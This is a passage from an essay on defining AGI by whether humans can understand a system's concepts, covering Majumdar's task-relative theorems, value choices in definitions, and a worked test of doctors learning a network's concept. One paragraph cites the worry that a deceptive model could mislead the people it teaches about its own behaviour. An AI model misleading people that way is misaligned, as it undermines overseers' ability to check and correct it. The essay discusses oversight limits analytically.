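The second premise is plausible because a fast machine can sometimes replace a concept with a longer search. One system might use a single very large concept where an equally capable system uses many small ones and more computation. The term "poisonous" passes the corresponding test, since two substances that do the same harm to the same people are equally poisonous.

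A defender could reject the first premise and argue, like Ruthenis, that generality depends on how a system works inside. But Ruthenis defines generality by whether the system builds new abstractions and plans with them. That definition gives no reason why the limits of human learners should matter.

### Whether rival criteria escape

Other definitions of AGI also refer to people. A translation program that outperforms 91% of skilled translators is rated "Expert" in translation on the DeepMind grid. If translators improve and the program then outperforms only 88% of them, its rating drops to "Competent" even though the program has not changed.

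In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) goes further and calls "human-level intelligence" a "sociological comparison" that cannot define anything. People differ in their schooling, culture and access to tools, and nobody has agreed on which tasks to compare or how to add up the results. This is too harsh, because a tester can choose the group, the year and the tasks, and then compare that group with the machine. But Majumdar is right that the phrase has no exact meaning until someone makes those choices.

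Majumdar's alternative is to attach the choices to every claim. The statement that a system is AGI becomes

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B),

where

- A is the system,
- T is the set of tasks that it might face,
- μ is the task distribution, meaning how likely each task is to come up,
- Π measures how well the system does a task, and
- B limits its computing power, memory, practice, time and use of tools.

The system must then meet nine requirements, including doing well on a wide range of tasks, adapting quickly to a new one, benefiting from earlier experience, and accurately estimating its own chances of success. The breadth requirement is that the system reaches a pass mark θ on a task drawn from μ with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated failure rate.

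Majumdar's central theorem states that the same system can be AGI for one task distribution and not for another. Suppose a system succeeds at 98% of office tasks and 40% of medical tasks, and δ is 10%. If nine tasks in ten are office tasks, it succeeds at

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 40% = 92.2%,

so it is broad enough. If half the tasks are medical, it succeeds at 69% and is not. The published proof uses the most extreme case, in which all the weight falls on a single task that the system does well or badly. This settles the matter for breadth, though it does not properly deal with some of the other requirements, such as benefiting from experience.

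A related theorem concerns the worst distribution a tester could choose. A system can do well under every distribution only if it does well at every task. For example, if a system scores 0.99 on 999 tasks and zero on one, a tester can bring its expected score down to zero by giving that one task all the weight.

Majumdar also says that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can cost a system its status as AGI, but the proof covers only changes larger than δ. Suppose a system fails 1% of tasks and may fail 5%. If a fraction η of the weight moves to tasks it cannot do, it fails

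1% × (1 − η) + η

of the time, which stays below 5% until η reaches about 4%. The theorem that rules out universal robustness has a similar gap, because its proof works only if the tolerated failure rate is zero.

The last main result is that no program can read the code of any possible system and always decide correctly whether it is AGI. Majumdar derives this from Rice's theorem, a result in computer science about what one program can determine about another, and concludes that an AI cannot reliably certify itself or its successor as AGI. But the theorem concerns programs that may run forever. If the test has a finite list of tasks and a fixed time limit, a tester could run the system on every task.

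The relativity theorem holds despite these objections, and it is the one that bears on the comprehension criterion. Legg and Hutter's measure similarly depends on the choice of reference machine. But being relative to tasks is part of what "general" means, since something is always general over some range. A general hospital, for example, is general only over medical conditions. The ordinary meaning of "general" does not refer to people who are trying to understand, so a defender of the comprehension criterion has to give a reason for including them.

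### Values in the definitions

Someone also has to choose the tasks. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that these choices express political, social and ethical values. It calls intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. A doctor who calls someone healthy, for example, describes the person's body and also implies that it is in good condition. Similarly, people who call behavior intelligent usually approve of it in some respect.

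Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find such choices throughout the definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter counts economically valuable work, and so treats other work as less important. Morris and colleagues exclude physical tasks without explaining why, although these are no harder to measure. Most tests compare a machine with one person working alone, though they could use a team or a whole society. Legg and Hutter measure how well an agent achieves its goals and ignore whether it can tell which goals are worth having. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want people to make such choices openly and to give those affected by AI a say. They do not regard the choices themselves as mistakes.

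The comprehension criterion requires a value judgment about whose understanding matters, but this does not make its results subjective. A school board may decide for political reasons to test history rather than music, and a pupil's history score is still a fact, though it would be a mistake to call it the pupil's overall ability. Similarly, if only the understanding of a company's engineers matters, a system could count as fully understood even if none of the people whose loans or medical care it decided could follow it.

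### Choosing the observers

A defender can repair the criterion by specifying the people, the time and the tools in advance. If the people are members of the public with an hour, the criterion is far too easy to meet. The small network that adds by using rotations can do nothing else, yet most of them could not understand it.

Specialists given several years to study a concept are a better choice, but someone must decide which specialists, since a biologist may not understand a chess concept and a grandmaster may not understand a pattern in proteins. The natural solution is to let anyone try and to count the concept as understood if at least one person succeeds.

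Saying that a concept is beyond "all of humanity" could mean that no individual can learn it, or that no group can. A thousand people could each learn one part of a rule and apply the whole rule together, even if none of them knew all of it, as the staff of a large company do with its procedures. If groups count, far fewer concepts will be beyond humanity, but it is less clear that anyone understands the concepts that only a group can learn.

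The defender also needs a way to tell whether a person has succeeded. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, a Google DeepMind paper, suggest testing whether people can predict how the concept applies to new cases. They write the concept as a function

f(x, y) = c,

where x is an input, y is the system's output, and c states whether the concept applies. The learner sees x, and perhaps y, and guesses c. In their example, a model teaches a person "superhuman chess concept 23" with examples and quizzes, and the person then has to judge new positions. If nobody can get the correct answers from the machine, they would measure a practical result instead, such as whether the player's rating rises.

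This test suits people who can use an idea without being able to state it, as some of the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts apparently could. But a person can predict well without understanding. If 95% of messages are harmless, someone who answers "harmless" every time will agree with a good spam filter about 95% of the time. The test cases therefore need to be balanced, and some should differ from the examples in the lessons.

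Kim and colleagues warn that such studies are expensive and hard to repeat because learners and conversations vary. They suggest using language models in place of human learners during development. That could help researchers improve a lesson, but it could not show that a concept is beyond human understanding, since a language model does not have the same limits as a person.

### A worked example

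Here is how researchers might test the concept that the hospital's drug network uses to separate high-scoring patients from low-scoring ones. All the numbers are invented.

1. They recruit 90 doctors. Half study examples with explanations, and half study the same examples alone.
2. Everyone has 100 hours and may use computers, but not the network itself.
3. Everyone then judges 200 new patients, half of whom have high scores, so guessing gives about 50%.
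4. The researchers set the pass mark at 90% before they begin.

They convert the share of correct answers, a, into a score that is zero for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction:

u = (a − 0.5) / 0.5

The doctors who studied only examples average 58%, so u is 0.16. Those who also had explanations average 71%, which raises u to 0.42. The explanations helped, but the average doctor is still far from the pass mark.

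The criterion requires that *nobody* can understand the concept, so the best student matters more than the average. Suppose the best one gets 91%. With 45 students in the group, this could be luck. A student with a long-run accuracy of about 87% has roughly a one in eight chance of getting 90% or more on a test of this length. The researchers therefore test the best student on 200 more patients. The score falls to 86%, so nobody has understood the concept under these conditions.

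The result changes with the conditions:

| Who tries | Time | Help | Best score on a retest | Understood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 1 hour | a written explanation | 55% | No |
| Doctors | 100 hours | explanations and computers | 86% | No |
| Doctors | 1,000 hours | explanations and computers | 93% | Yes |
| Doctors | 100 hours | an AI tutor, but no AI during the test | 94% | Yes |
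| Doctors | 100 hours | an AI that also advises them during the test | 99% | Disputed |

Each row gives an objective result, like a toxicology result for a given species and dose, but the network does not determine which row should count.

### Explanations from another AI

The two rows with AI help differ in whether the AI is present during the test. In one, the AI tutors the doctor beforehand, and a doctor who then scores 94% without it has learned the concept. In the other, the AI advises during the test and may be supplying all the answers. A doctor can repeat those answers without understanding the concept, just as a child can use a calculator without understanding long division.

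Many cases fall in between. A doctor might know the general idea and ask the AI only for details, as engineers look up constants. Testers could remove the AI's help one piece at a time and see how far the scores drop.

In *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Hubinger argues that the fall in interpretability at the end of Olah's curve, where concepts become alien, is "just an artifact of using a human overseer". He thinks interpretability might keep rising, or at least level off at a high level, with an "amplified" overseer, roughly a person who has AI systems to help examine a model.

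If he is right, the comprehension criterion gives different results for people with and without AI assistants. Allowing assistants would also keep moving the boundary. Better AI would form harder concepts, but it would also make better assistants to explain them, so a system might never qualify as AGI however capable it became. A defender can prevent this by forbidding assistants, but the criterion would then measure what people can do without a tool that many of them use every day, which seems as arbitrary as forbidding pencil and paper.

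An AI's explanation can also be wrong in a way that the test misses. Suppose the tutor teaches a simpler rule that agrees with the drug network for 98% of patients. A doctor who learned that rule perfectly would score about 98% on a random test, but the other 2% might be the patients whom drug B would kill. Researchers can reduce this risk by looking for cases on which rival explanations disagree and adding them to the test.

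Explanations from the system under study need particular care. Kim and colleagues note that models often cannot accurately explain their own behavior, and that a deceptive model could mislead the people it is teaching. They consider direct inspection of a model's internals better suited to high-stakes uses. They also suggest combining explanation with inspection in "open-model surgery", where researchers would switch off or strengthen parts of a model while it explained itself, then check its explanation against what changed.

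### A limit on checking

The repaired test may be more useful for finding where people can no longer check a system's work than for separating narrow AI from AGI. Kim and colleagues worry that human understanding will fall behind as language models advance, especially among people without technical training. That problem does not depend on whether anyone calls the models AGI.

People can sometimes check a result without understanding how a system reached it. Anyone with a calculator can confirm the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and a hospital can run a trial to see whether patients do better when the network chooses their drug. Understanding matters more when nobody can test the result in time. If an AI proposes a thirty-year plan for a country's power grid, officials cannot wait thirty years to see whether it works, so they have to judge the reasons for it. They cannot do that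 if the reasons rest on a concept they are unable to learn.

For this purpose, it helps that the test depends on the observer. A regulator with six months and a team of specialists may follow a system that a nurse with ten minutes cannot. Each needs an answer for their own situation, just as a vet needs to know the lethal dose for a dog and not for an average animal. The table for the drug network would show a hospital how much training its reviewers need, and that reviewers with only an hour of it would do little better than guessing.

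A test for this purpose should also cover more than single concepts, because a system may have too many for one person to learn, even if each is easy. If there were ten million concepts and each took a minute to learn, a thousand inspectors could divide the list and finish in a month. But each inspector would know only a thousandth of the concepts, and could easily miss a dangerous plan that combined concepts from different parts of the list.
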